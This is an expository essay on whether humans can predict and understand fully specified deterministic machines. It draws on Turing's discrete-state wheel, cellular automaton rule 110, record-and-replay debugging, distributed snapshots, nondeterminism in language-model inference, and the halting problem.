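# Can humans grasp the behaviour of deterministic machines whose full state is specified?

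## What it means to specify a machine and what it means to grasp it

In a deterministic machine, the present state and input allow exactly one next state. Digital computers are deterministic when they work as designed. Unlike with most complicated objects, an engineer can in principle write down everything that matters about a computer at a given moment, along with the rule for what happens next. Yet the people who build and program computers are still surprised by the results. This raises three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others: whether anyone can know such a machine's complete state, whether anyone can then predict its behaviour, and whether a human being can understand that behaviour.

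A machine's state is everything about it at a given moment that, together with its rule and its inputs, determines what it does next. The state doesn't include the colour of the casing, or anything about the machine's history except the traces it has left inside. Two machines of the same design that are in the same state and receive the same inputs from then on will behave identically, even if they reached that state in different ways.

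To specify a deterministic machine, one has to give a set of possible states, a starting state s_0 and a next-state rule f. Time runs in steps. If s_t is the state at step t and i_t the input at that step, then

s_(t+1) = f(s_t, i_t)

The rule returns exactly one state for each pair of state and input. A machine can meet this definition even if nobody knows f or s_0, and even if its sequence of states looks disorderly.

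### A wheel, a lever and a lamp

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave a very small example. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, describes a wheel that clicks round through 120 degrees once a second, unless someone outside stops it with a lever. A lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. The positions are the states q1, q2 and q3, the lever supplies the input (i0 or i1), and the whole machine, as Turing (1950) tabulated it, comes to this:

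| Present state | Next state with the lever off (i0) | Next state with the lever on (i1) | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | q2 | q1 | dark |
| q2 | q3 | q2 | dark |
| q3 | q1 | q3 | lit |

Suppose the wheel starts in q1 and the lever is off for two clicks, on for one and off for one. The wheel goes to q2, then q3, stays at q3, and returns to q1. Someone who can see only the lamp sees it dark, dark, lit, lit, dark.

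That observer knows less than the table's owner, because a dark lamp could mean either q1 or q2. If the lever is off, the observer can wait for the lamp to come on and will know the state exactly from then on. If the lever is on and the lamp is dark, the observer will learn nothing more, however long they watch.

Turing conceded that strictly speaking no machine of this kind exists, because everything moves continuously. A light switch passes through intermediate positions between off and on, but for most purposes people can ignore them. He called it a convenient fiction that the switch is always either on or off.

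### A row of cells

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change together, by one rule that depends only on nearby cells. In the simplest family, the elementary cellular automata, there is a single row of cells, each cell holds 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends on its own present value and those of its two immediate neighbours. Three cells with two possible values each can form 2^3 = 8 neighbourhoods. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each neighbourhood, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules.

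The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the standard way of numbering them: list the neighbourhoods from 111 down to 000, write the eight results in that order, and read them as a binary number. Rule 110, for instance, has the results 01101110, which is 110 in binary:

| Neighbourhood | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the middle cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

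Anyone can run this machine with a pencil. Start with a single 1 and treat every cell beyond the edges as 0:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 |

In the first step, the cell to the left of the 1 has the neighbourhood 001, so it becomes 1. The 1 itself has the neighbourhood 010 and stays 1. The cell to its right has 100 and the remaining cells have 000, so they all stay 0. The second step adds another 1 on the left in the same way, which makes three in a row. The middle 1 now has the neighbourhood 111, which has not occurred before, and the third step turns it into a 0. Someone who had seen only the first two steps would probably have guessed that the machine grows a solid block of 1s, one cell longer each time.

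The state of this machine is the entire row. Seven cells allow 2^7 = 128 states and a hundred cells allow about 10^30, but the rule has eight entries however long the row is. A machine can therefore be specified by a list of every state with its successor, as the wheel can, or by a rule that produces any line of that list. A long row of cells has too many states for anyone to list, but anybody with the eight entries can work out the successor of any given state.

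### Five achievements that people run together

A person can know how a machine like this behaves in at least five ways. The wheel is small enough for a person to know its behaviour in all of these ways.

| Achievement | What it takes | In the case of the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the state | A complete record of the machine at one moment | Look at which position the wheel is in |
| Computing a later state at all | Applying the rule, by any method and in any amount of time | Follow the table click by click |
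| Computing it faster than the machine does | Having the answer before the machine gets there | Divide the number of clicks by three and keep the remainder |
| A person doing so unaided | The same, with at most pencil and paper | Do the division in one's head |
| Understanding why it happens | Being able to say why the machine behaves as it does and what it would do if things differed, without replaying every step | Three clicks make a full turn, so the lamp lights every third second; with four positions it would be every fourth |

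Following the table click by click is simulation, which means finding a later state by working through all the steps before it. A shortcut is a method that finds a later state in substantially fewer steps than simulation. Division is a shortcut for this wheel because, with the lever off, the wheel returns to the same state every three clicks. If it starts in q1, simulation takes a billion steps to find its state after a billion clicks. A single division finds the same state, since a billion divided by three leaves a remainder of one, which puts the wheel one click past q1, at q2.

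Without using any shortcut, a forecaster can work out what a machine will do before the machine does it, by simulating it on faster hardware. A computer that runs twice as fast simulates an hour of the machine's behaviour in half an hour, but still computes every step. Whether a shortcut exists is a separate question. Wolfram calls the absence of one computational irreducibility.

Computing the machine's state after a given number of steps is comparatively simple, since it only requires applying f that many times. Questions about the whole future are harder, and for some of them, such as whether an arbitrary program ever stops (the halting problem), no general method exists.

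The five achievements also do not form a sequence in which each requires the one before it. A clerk with the eight entries of rule 110 could fill in a thousand rows of a thousand cells in about twelve days, working nonstop at one cell a second, and still have no idea why the patterns look as they do. Conversely, many people understand why a pocket calculator returns correct products but cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. Turing described prediction without reading the state. He expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be very largely ignorant of what went on inside it, but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

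### How far a person can follow by hand

The wheel clicks once a second, which a person can keep up with. Take instead a machine that performs a billion steps a second, and let a person work through its steps at one a second. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a billion steps take

1,000,000,000 / 31,600,000 ≈ 32 years

and that is for one second of the machine's running, with no sleep. At eight hours a day it comes to about 95 years. One minute of the machine's running would take about 1,900 years of unbroken work. The assumed pace is also generous, since one step of a real processor can change many digits at once.

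People also make mistakes. Ada Lovelace, the English mathematician who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, gave an example from astronomy. Several astronomers had calculated the moon's motion, and about 295 of the coefficients could be compared. Fourteen differed in sign between calculations, and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly. Some of the disagreement may have come from the observations rather than the arithmetic, but Lovelace thought errors in the calculations were the more usual cause.

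This arithmetic shows that an unaided person cannot simulate a fast machine for any useful length of time, though a shortcut may still exist. The same division that predicts the slow wheel would predict one that clicked a billion times a second just as easily. The arithmetic also does not bear directly on understanding, which by definition does not require replaying the steps.

### Laplace's intellect and the Manchester computer

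The idea that complete knowledge of the present would give complete knowledge of the future is older than computers. Its best-known statement is in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked readers to regard the present state of the universe as the effect of its earlier state and the cause of the next. He imagined an intelligence that knew, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the situation of every being in it, and that was vast enough to analyse these data. "For it, nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the past and the future alike.

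Laplace's forces correspond to the next-state rule, and his list of situations corresponds to the state. He assumed the intelligence had the computing power it needed. He also wrote that it would embrace the movements of the largest bodies and the lightest atom in a single formula. If he meant a formula that can be solved for any date, he assumed a shortcut as well. Determinism guarantees neither the computing power nor the shortcut. Laplace made no such claim for people. He wrote that the human mind, in the perfection it had given to astronomy, offered only a "feeble idea" of such an intelligence.

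Turing brought up Laplace immediately after the wheel, and remarked that predicting a discrete machine is "rather nearer to practicability" than predicting the universe, where small errors can have large effects later. Moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre, he wrote, might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Discrete machines don't have this sensitivity. Even with a physical machine instead of an ideal one, reasonably accurate knowledge of the state now gives reasonably accurate knowledge any number of steps later.

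That is right about small errors that leave a switch recognisably on or off, but not about an error of one whole digit. Under rule 110, a row of all 0s stays that way for ever, while a row with a single 1 produces the growing pattern above. Anyone who misreads that one cell will get every later row wrong. A forecaster can get every digit of a discrete machine's state exactly right, but a single wrong digit can ruin the forecast as badly as a tiny error can in the case of the avalanche.

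Turing put the number of possible states of the computer then working at Manchester at about 2^165,000, or about 10^50,000 (rounded from 10^49,670). The exponent 165,000 is the number of binary digits needed to specify a state. A few lines later, as a sample of how one might describe the machine's storage, he listed an inventory that gives a higher figure: 64 magnetic tracks of 2,560 digits each, eight electronic tubes of 1,280, and about 300 digits of miscellaneous storage. He correctly gave the total as 174,380 digits, which would mean about 10^52,500 states. The tracks alone hold 163,840 digits, so perhaps he had mainly those in mind when he wrote 165,000. He did not explain the difference, but it does not affect his argument.

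The Manchester machine could be in any of some 10^50,000 states, so a table like the wheel's, with a line for every state, would have needed that many lines. But the machine was in only one state at a time, and recording that state took 165,000 binary digits, or about 20 kilobytes. A clerk who copied one digit a second could have written it down in under two days.

This complicates Turing's statement that one can predict what a discrete machine will do given its table. We have the table for the wheel, but nobody could ever have the full table for the Manchester computer, so anyone predicting its behaviour has to work out each line from the machine's design as it comes up. Turing proposed giving this job to another digital computer, which can imitate any discrete machine if it has enough storage, enough speed and the right program. That would simulate the machine, but it leaves open what a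 person would learn from the simulation.

All of this assumes that someone has the specification. Someone who sees only the machine's outputs is in a much weaker position. Turing set up a program on the Manchester machine that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. It used only 1,000 units of storage, well under a hundredth of the machine's total. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the reply to a number they had not tried, though he reported no attempts.

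### Lovelace's objection and Turing's surprises

Lovelace warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the Analytical Engine. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) recounts that the physicist Douglas Hartree objected from 1946 to the phrase "electronic brain" for electronic computers, arguing that these machines do precisely what their operators instruct them to do. He quoted Lovelace in support in a 1949 book, about a century after she wrote.

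Turing answered one version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, by saying that machines surprised him very often. This was often because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect, or had calculated in a hurry and taken risks, such as assuming that the voltage at one point must be the same as at another. He thought the view that machines cannot surprise us rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, the assumption that as soon as a mind has a fact, it has all the consequences of that fact.

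In his 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing distinguished giving an order from foreseeing its results. He said that a programmed computer's behaviour is completely determined and that, short of a mechanical fault, it can only do what we order it to do. But he said we do not necessarily know what the consequences of our orders will be, just as a gardener who plants a seed need not understand germination for the plant to come up. Lovelace might not have disagreed. Turing pointed out that her sentence does not contain the word "only", which people tend to add when they repeat it. She had also allowed that one could invent an arbitrary law for a series, set the engine to work, and get numbers nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she doubted that this would be of much practical use.

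Turing's surprises prove that a competent person sometimes failed to predict a deterministic machine he knew well, but not that he could not have predicted it. By his own account, more care would have prevented many of them. The surprises also do not show what kind of grasp he lacked. In the voltage example he was wrong about the state of the equipment, so even flawless reasoning from there would have misled him. A surprise can also give way to complete understanding a minute later, when the person finds the bad assumption. A lack of surprise does not prove understanding either, since someone who has watched the lamp flash every third second will not be surprised by the next flash but may know nothing about the wheel.

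Bringsjord and colleagues argued in 2001 that computers surprise us only in a very superficial sense, according to a passage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprinted by Mind Matters (2020). On their view, computers do things we did not intend because we were not clever or careful enough, or because the hardware failed, and none of this amounts to originating anything. Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, observes that Lovelace's notes never mention surprise, and that originating something is neither necessary nor sufficient for surprising someone. She calls a surprise trivial when it stems merely from our limited ability to store and process data. That seems a fair reason to set Turing's examples aside in a discussion of creativity, but trivial surprises are the relevant ones for whether people can grasp machines, because those same limits are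 what keep a person from grasping a fully specified machine.

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci offered a stricter standard, the Lovelace Test. As *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014) summarises it, a program passes if it produces an output through a repeatable process, not a hardware fluke, and its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it did so. The paper also reports the criticism that no program could pass, because anyone with the resources to build it could explain its output given enough time.

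Whether the criticism succeeds depends on what counts as explaining. If a complete list of the steps from the starting state to the output is an explanation, the designer can always supply one, though writing out one second of a machine that runs a billion steps per second would take 32 years by hand. But if an explanation must give the reason for the output, and also cover what would have happened under a different program or input, the list may not contain one, however long the designer spends copying out steps. Turing had noticed something similar in his own work. In ordinary computing, he wrote, the programmer aims to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment, and achieves this only with a struggle. He added that most of the programs we could put into the machine would make it do something "that we cannot make sense of at all".

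## Evidence from working computers: can the complete state be read?

Turing's Manchester computer needed about 165,000 binary digits to record its state. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory needs about 130 billion for the memory alone, roughly 800,000 times as many. Engineers still routinely read states of that size, which they can do because digital circuits discard small physical differences.

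### Why an exact copy is possible

A bit in a chip is a voltage, and heat, manufacturing differences and noise from neighbouring wires all shift voltages slightly. In a circuit that runs on one volt, a logic gate that receives 0.15 volts instead of 0 responds as it would to 0. Its output comes from the power supply and is close to either 0 volts or 1, so the error isn't passed on to the next gate. In an analogue circuit, the error would add to those of later steps.

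Anyone reading the state only has to find out whether each voltage is above or below a threshold. Similarly, a copy of a printed page can have exactly the same letters as the original, even though its ink is different and lies in slightly different places.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, bases an argument about brains on this property. If everything that matters about a system lies in a clean digital layer, an outsider can read and copy that layer exactly without damaging the original, then run the copy to see what the original will do. Ordinary computers have such a layer. Nobody knows whether brains do, since what a neuron does next might depend on microscopic details that no scanner could record without destroying the tissue. Aaronson regards this as an unsolved scientific question, and he is sceptical of the picture of human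 freedom that he builds on one possible answer. He also points out that Turing, in the 1951 radio talk, listed the predictability of brains among the assumptions one could reasonably challenge, because the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics rules out such predictions.

Quantum mechanics has to come in somewhere if a state is to be uncopyable in principle. A very intricate classical state is only hard to copy, and better instruments would help. For quantum states there is a proof, the no-cloning theorem, which *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) sets out in its short form. Suppose a machine copies a 0 correctly, so that |0⟩ becomes |0⟩|0⟩, and also copies a 1 correctly, so that |1⟩ becomes |1⟩|1⟩. Now give it a mixture of the two, a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Quantum operations are linear, which means that the machine must act on each part separately, and the result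 is

a|0⟩|0⟩ + b|1⟩|1⟩

Two true copies would be (a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩), which multiplies out to

a²|0⟩|0⟩ + ab|0⟩|1⟩ + ab|1⟩|0⟩ + b²|1⟩|1⟩

These are equal only if a or b is zero, which means the original was a plain 0 or a plain 1. So the theorem does not rule out copying the bits in a digital computer, even though its chips obey quantum mechanics. A state can be copied perfectly when the set of alternatives it belongs to is known in advance, and for a bit in a working chip those alternatives are 0 and 1.

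### How engineers read a state

The simplest method is a memory dump, in which software copies the contents of memory into a file. Operating systems often do this when a program crashes. If the program keeps running during the copying, the first part of the file comes from an earlier moment than the last, so the file may describe a state the machine was never in. A dump also leaves out the small stores inside the processor unless somebody saves them separately.

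Chip makers reach many of those small stores with scan chains. A processor holds its working bits in circuits called flip-flops. In a special test mode, extra wiring joins the flip-flops into a long line, and each tick of the clock moves every bit one place along. The bits come out at a pin on the chip, and new ones can go in at the other end. At 50 million ticks a second, a chain of a million flip-flops empties in a fiftieth of a second. Researchers have gone further with one old processor, the 6502, and mapped every transistor.

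A checkpoint is a saved state from which a program can resume. The operating system can let the running program and the checkpoint share memory, copying a block only when the program is about to change it. The debugger rr makes its checkpoints this way, typically in under ten milliseconds.

### What an exact replay has to record

A dump covers a single moment, but a programmer looking for a fault usually wants to know how the program got there. Record-and-replay tools save enough about one run to repeat it exactly, any number of times. Developers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, built rr to do this for ordinary Linux programs. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, explain that the approach relies on processors being mostly deterministic. The tool can therefore leave out anything the processor will recompute during replay.

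They begin by drawing a boundary. The program's own memory and registers (the processor's small working stores) are inside it. The kernel, which is the core of the operating system, is outside, together with disks, networks and all other programs. For the replay to be exact, rr has to have:

1. The starting contents of memory, including the program's files. rr keeps clones of these, which take up almost no space until somebody changes the originals.
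2. The result of every system call, meaning every request the program makes to the kernel, such as reading a file. rr saves whatever the kernel changed in the program's memory and registers. During the replay it opens no files and simply puts the saved values in place.
3. The order in which the program's threads ran. Threads are parts of one program that take turns or run side by side and share memory.
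4. The exact point at which each signal from outside interrupted the program.
5. The results of the few processor instructions that are not deterministic, such as the one that reads the chip's time counter.

The third item matters when, for example, two threads each add 1 to a counter that holds 5. If one finishes before the other starts, the counter ends at 7. If both read the 5 before either writes, both write 6 and one addition is lost. The program is the same in both cases, and so is its input in the ordinary sense. rr handles this by letting only one thread run at a time and recording every switch. This slightly narrows the range of behaviour that can occur during recording. rr can still catch many timing faults, but not those that arise only when changes to memory reach different processor cores in different orders.

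Interrupts were harder, because rr has to deliver each one at the same point in the program's progress, which a clock cannot measure. Counters of completed instructions were unreliable on the Intel-type processors that O'Callahan and colleagues knew, partly because an instruction that has to wait for memory to load starts again and is counted twice. They found only one dependable counter on modern Intel chips, which counts completed conditional branches (the points where a program goes one way or the other). rr uses that count and the contents of the registers to identify a point in the program's progress. The processor also fires its interrupts late, often by dozens of instructions, so during replay rr requests each one early and then advances in short steps until the count and registers match.

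The measurements come from a laptop with a four-core processor:

| Task | Normal time | Recording, compared with normal | Replay, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying 15,200 files | 1.04 s | 1.49× | 0.72× |
| Compiling a large program | 20.99 s | 7.85× | 11.93× |
| JavaScript benchmark | 32.73 s | 1.79× | 1.56× |
| Firefox web-form tests | 23.74 s | 1.49× | 1.01× |
| Network file-server test | 31.75 s | 1.57× | 1.23× |

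Compiling slows down when recorded because it normally uses several cores at once and starts 2,430 separate processes. Restricting it to one core makes it 3.36 times slower even without recording. The file copy replays faster than it originally ran because the replay skips most of the kernel's work.

*iReplayer* (2018) suggests that recording parallel programs need not add so much overhead. It reports that its tool replays multithreaded programs identically with an average recording overhead of 3%, though only if they coordinate their threads by standard methods. Sources disagree somewhat about storage. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) describes rr's logs as quite large, but O'Callahan and colleagues measured between 0.08 and 19 megabytes a second after compression, excluding cloned files, and say that storage has not been a concern in real use.

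### Physical faults below the digital layer

All of this assumes that the hardware follows its rule. Cosmic radiation, or traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging, can leave enough charge in a memory cell to turn a 0 into a 1. If the thirteenth digit from the right in a binary count changes this way, the count increases by 4,096. Neither an instruction nor an input caused the change, so rr would not record it, and the replay would differ from the original run.

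Servers commonly guard against this by storing eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, which can correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. Even without that protection, the state can still be read after a bit flips, because a memory dump records the wrong digit as it would any other. The flip does, however, put the machine in a state that the next-state rule did not allow.

Another fault directly affects reading, but only briefly. A flip-flop takes in a new value at each tick of the clock. If its input changes at the moment of the tick, as can happen with a key press or any other signal not synchronised to the clock, the flip-flop can get stuck at a voltage between those that represent 0 and 1. Engineers call this metastability. Electrical noise soon pushes the circuit to 0 or 1, and the chance that it is still in between after a time t is proportional to e^(−t/τ), where τ depends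 on the circuit. With a τ of 20 picoseconds and a wait of one nanosecond, the factor is e^(−50), or about 2 in 10^22.

Designers therefore place a second flip-flop after the first and give the first a full clock cycle to settle. This makes intermediate states rare enough for engineers to ignore, as Turing ignored the intermediate positions of his light switch, but their probability never reaches zero.

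### Machines with no common moment

A system's complete state is its state at a single moment, but computers spread over a network share no moment that any of them can observe. Suppose two bank branches, P and Q, hold 100 and 50 pounds, and P sends 10 to Q. If P records its balance before sending the money and Q records its balance after receiving it, the recorded balances add up to 160 pounds, although only 150 exist.

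*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) describes a way to record the state of a network of computers without stopping them. One computer records its own state, then sends a message called a marker down every outgoing line before it sends anything else. A computer that receives a marker for the first time records its own state, records the line that delivered the marker as empty, and sends out markers in the same way. If a computer has already recorded its state when a marker arrives, it records as "in transit" any messages that arrived on that line after it recorded its state and before the marker. The method requires that the lines deliver every message, in order.

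In the bank example, suppose P records its 100 pounds, sends Q a marker and then sends Q 10 pounds. Before the marker arrives, Q sends 20 pounds to P. When the marker arrives, Q records its 30 pounds and records the line from P as empty, because the 10 pounds are behind the marker. Q then sends a marker back to P. P receives the 20 pounds before that marker, so it records them as in transit.

| | At P | On the way to Q | At Q | On the way to P |
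|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| P has sent 10 | 90 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Q has sent 20 | 90 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| P has received 20 | 110 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Recorded snapshot | 100 | 0 | 30 | 20 |

The snapshot adds up to 150, but it matches none of the four states the system went through. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo give a similar example, in which the recorded state never occurred, but the system could have reached it from its starting state and gone on from it to its final state. In the example here, the recorded state would have occurred if Q had sent its money first.

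That is enough to restart the system after a crash. It is also enough to detect stable properties, which was Chandy and Lamport's main aim. These properties stay true once they become true, such as a computation having finished or a set of machines being deadlocked. That is not enough, however, to establish what all the machines were doing at exactly noon.

### One prompt, eighty answers

Language models seem to be a strong counterexample to the idea that computers given the same input produce the same output. A language model is a large set of fixed numbers, called weights, which a program uses to score every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature zero the program always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time, but on most commercial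 services the text can vary from run to run.

The trouble begins with rounding. Computers usually store fractions and large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, explains this with three-digit decimals: 1,230 plus 23.4 is 1,253.4, but only 1,250 fits. Because each addition rounds, the order of the additions can change the total. Take the numbers 1,230, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact sum is 1,242, and round every result to the nearest three-digit number:

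| Order | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| From left to right | 1,230 + 4 → 1,230; + 4 → 1,230; + 4 → 1,230 | 1,230 |
| In two halves | 1,230 + 4 → 1,230; 4 + 4 = 8; 1,230 + 8 → 1,240 | 1,240 |

Real formats keep more digits, but they have the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that more digits make the differences smaller but don't guarantee that they vanish.

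Thinking Machines Lab ran one large matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU) 1,000 times with the same data, and every result was identical to the last bit. This is evidence against a popular explanation for why the order of addition varies from one run to the next, which is that the GPU's thousands of parallel units finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds up their results as they come in.

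Their explanation is that servers handle many users' requests in batches, and that the software chooses how to divide up each sum according to the size of the batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *CoRun* with a sum of four numbers. When the batch holds one request and the chip has two units, the software splits the sum into halves, as in the second line of the table, so that neither unit stands idle. With four requests, both units have enough work, so a single unit adds up each request's numbers from left to right. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

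In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens for each answer. There were 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers replaced the relevant routines with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

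The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

An answer can change completely after one such difference because the program feeds every token it chooses back into the model. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two answers to a request typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions. Answers that are simply right or wrong can change too. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on the server, and the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed.

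The popular explanation is partly right, however. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a single prompt on an Nvidia H100, with no other requests in the batch, and got two different texts from four identical runs. The variation stopped when they switched off one vendor-supplied routine. In one case, a score at the 280th token had moved from 24.625 to 24.5, enough to put a different token in first place. They did not establish what happens inside the routine. Batch size still seems to be the main cause, as Thinking Machines Lab argued, but its claim that no routine in a model's normal operation varies from run to run does not hold for every set-up.

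Developers adopted the fix quickly. SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, had a deterministic mode the same month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). At first the fix slowed servers considerably. Gond and colleagues saw a server's output fall from 931 tokens a second to about 415 when one of eleven requests needed a repeatable answer. Xin and colleagues have since reduced the delay per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. The Chinese company DeepSeek built order-preserving routines into its model from the start, and the company's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the overhead as minimal.

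### Where the boundary lies

Thinking Machines Lab observed that the server in their experiment was deterministic. Given exactly the same requests from all its users, it would have produced the same answers. It looked random only to a single user, because everyone else's requests were outside the system from that user's perspective.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that results from unmodified software on Nvidia chips repeated to the last bit once an outsider knew five things: the model of chip, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. The contents of the other requests in the batch made no difference. He then wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step on the graphics chip. In one component of a small Qwen model, it reproduced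 all 71 million intermediate values he compared. The exception was a routine, used with some compressed models, that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. He tested running models but not training them, where such routines are more common. Zhao and colleagues likewise do not guarantee that answers will match across different hardware or software versions.

Drawing the boundary wider often deals with an exception. Other users' requests become part of the input, and thread switches become part of the record. But in Cankaya's exception, the order of arrival depends on which parts of the chip are waiting for memory, on clock speeds and on whether the chip is slowing down because it is hot. A boundary wide enough to account for that order includes the temperature of the silicon, which has no digital layer and which nobody can copy exactly.

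The complete state of a digital computer can therefore be determined if someone draws the machine's boundary around parts that hold definite bits, and records or fixes whatever crosses it. For ordinary programs, rr does both, apart from rare hardware faults. Such a recording can only cover a run that has already happened, because nobody can log next week's key presses or server load in advance.

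## Proofs that some predictions must fail

A recording made with rr can reproduce exactly what a program did, but people usually want to know what it will do. In 1936, Turing proved that no general method can determine whether any given program will ever stop. From 1950 onwards, philosophers developed a related argument, the paradox of predictability, in which a machine receives a forecast of its own behaviour and does the opposite. Because these are proofs, faster computers and cleverer people can't overcome them, but they establish less than people often claim.

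### Programs that stop and programs that don't

A program that adds two numbers and prints the result obviously stops. One whose only instruction is to go back to its own beginning obviously doesn't. Many programs are not obvious either way. Take one that works through all positive whole numbers a, b and c and all exponents n greater than 2, one combination after another, and stops if it finds a case where

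a^n + b^n = c^n

A programmer can write a dozen-line program that tries every combination of positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and stops if it finds one where aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The French mathematician Pierre de Fermat claimed in the seventeenth century that no such numbers exist, which means that the program runs for ever, but nobody proved it until Andrew Wiles did in the 1990s. Running the program could not have proved it, because after any number of failures the next combination might still have worked.

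Simulating a program for long enough will therefore reveal that it stops, if it does, but simulation alone can never establish that a program runs for ever. The halting problem is to find a method that always determines correctly, in a finite time, whether a program stops.

### The halting proof

The proof relies on the fact that programs are text. A program that counts words can count the words in any text, including its own. Turing's version was about machines that print endless sequences of digits, but textbooks usually give it in this form:

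1. Assume that somebody has written a program H that solves the halting problem. H takes the text of a program and an input for that program. It always finishes, and it returns "stops" if the program would stop on that input and "runs for ever" if it would not.
2. Use H to write another program, D. D takes the text of any program and runs H to find out what that program does when its input is its own text. If H returns "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H returns "runs for ever", D stops at once.
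3. Run D on its own text.

| What H returns about D running on its own text | What D then does | Is H right? |
|---|---|---|
| "stops" | Runs for ever | No |
| "runs for ever" | Stops | No |

H must return one of the two answers, and both are wrong, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right. D contains only H and a simple reversal, so the assumption that H exists must be false.

For example, suppose H simulates a program for a million steps and returns "runs for ever" if the program hasn't stopped by then. When D runs on its own text, it first runs H, which simulates D running on its own text. The simulated D also starts by running H, which takes at least a million steps, so it is still running H when the simulation ends. H returns "runs for ever", and the real D then stops, so H is wrong.

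### One method for every program

The proof rules out a single method that works for every program and every input. For every method there is a program on which it fails, but different methods can fail on different programs. The proof therefore does not show that there is some program whose behaviour nobody can predict, though people easily mistake it for that claim.

In the example, D's behaviour is easy to predict, since it stops shortly after a million steps. A programmer could add a line to H that returns the correct answer for D. The new program, H2, would be right about D but wrong about D2, a version of D that contains H2 in place of H.

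For any single program and input, a correct method trivially exists. If one program always prints "stops" and another always prints "runs for ever", one of them must be right. For more than three centuries nobody knew which answer was right for a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, but that was ignorance about a single case, and it ended when Wiles proved the theorem. Work on the busy beaver problem has shown that a given set of mathematical axioms cannot settle whether certain individual programs stop, but the halting proof alone does not identify any of them.

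Programmers can also avoid the contradiction by allowing a checker to return "don't know". Suppose a checker always finishes and never makes a mistake, and suppose D stops whenever the checker returns "don't know". When the checker checks D running on D's own text, it can't return "stops" or "runs for ever", because D would make either answer wrong. It must return "don't know", so D stops. A person who follows this argument can therefore correctly predict a program about which the checker had no answer, and a second checker with the argument built in could do the same.

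### Rice's theorem

Whether a program stops is one of many questions about programs that no general method can answer. In 1953, the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof covering every property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general method can decide which programs have it.

| Question about a program | Is there a general method? |
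|---|---|
| Does it return the square of every number it receives? | No |
| Is there any input for which it returns 0? | No |
| Does it give the same results as a certain other program? | No |
| Is its text shorter than 1,000 characters? | Yes, count them |
| Does it stop within 1,000 steps when its input is 5? | Yes, run it for 1,000 steps |

The theorem does not cover the last two questions because they are about a program's text and its running time, which can both differ between programs that always give the same outputs.

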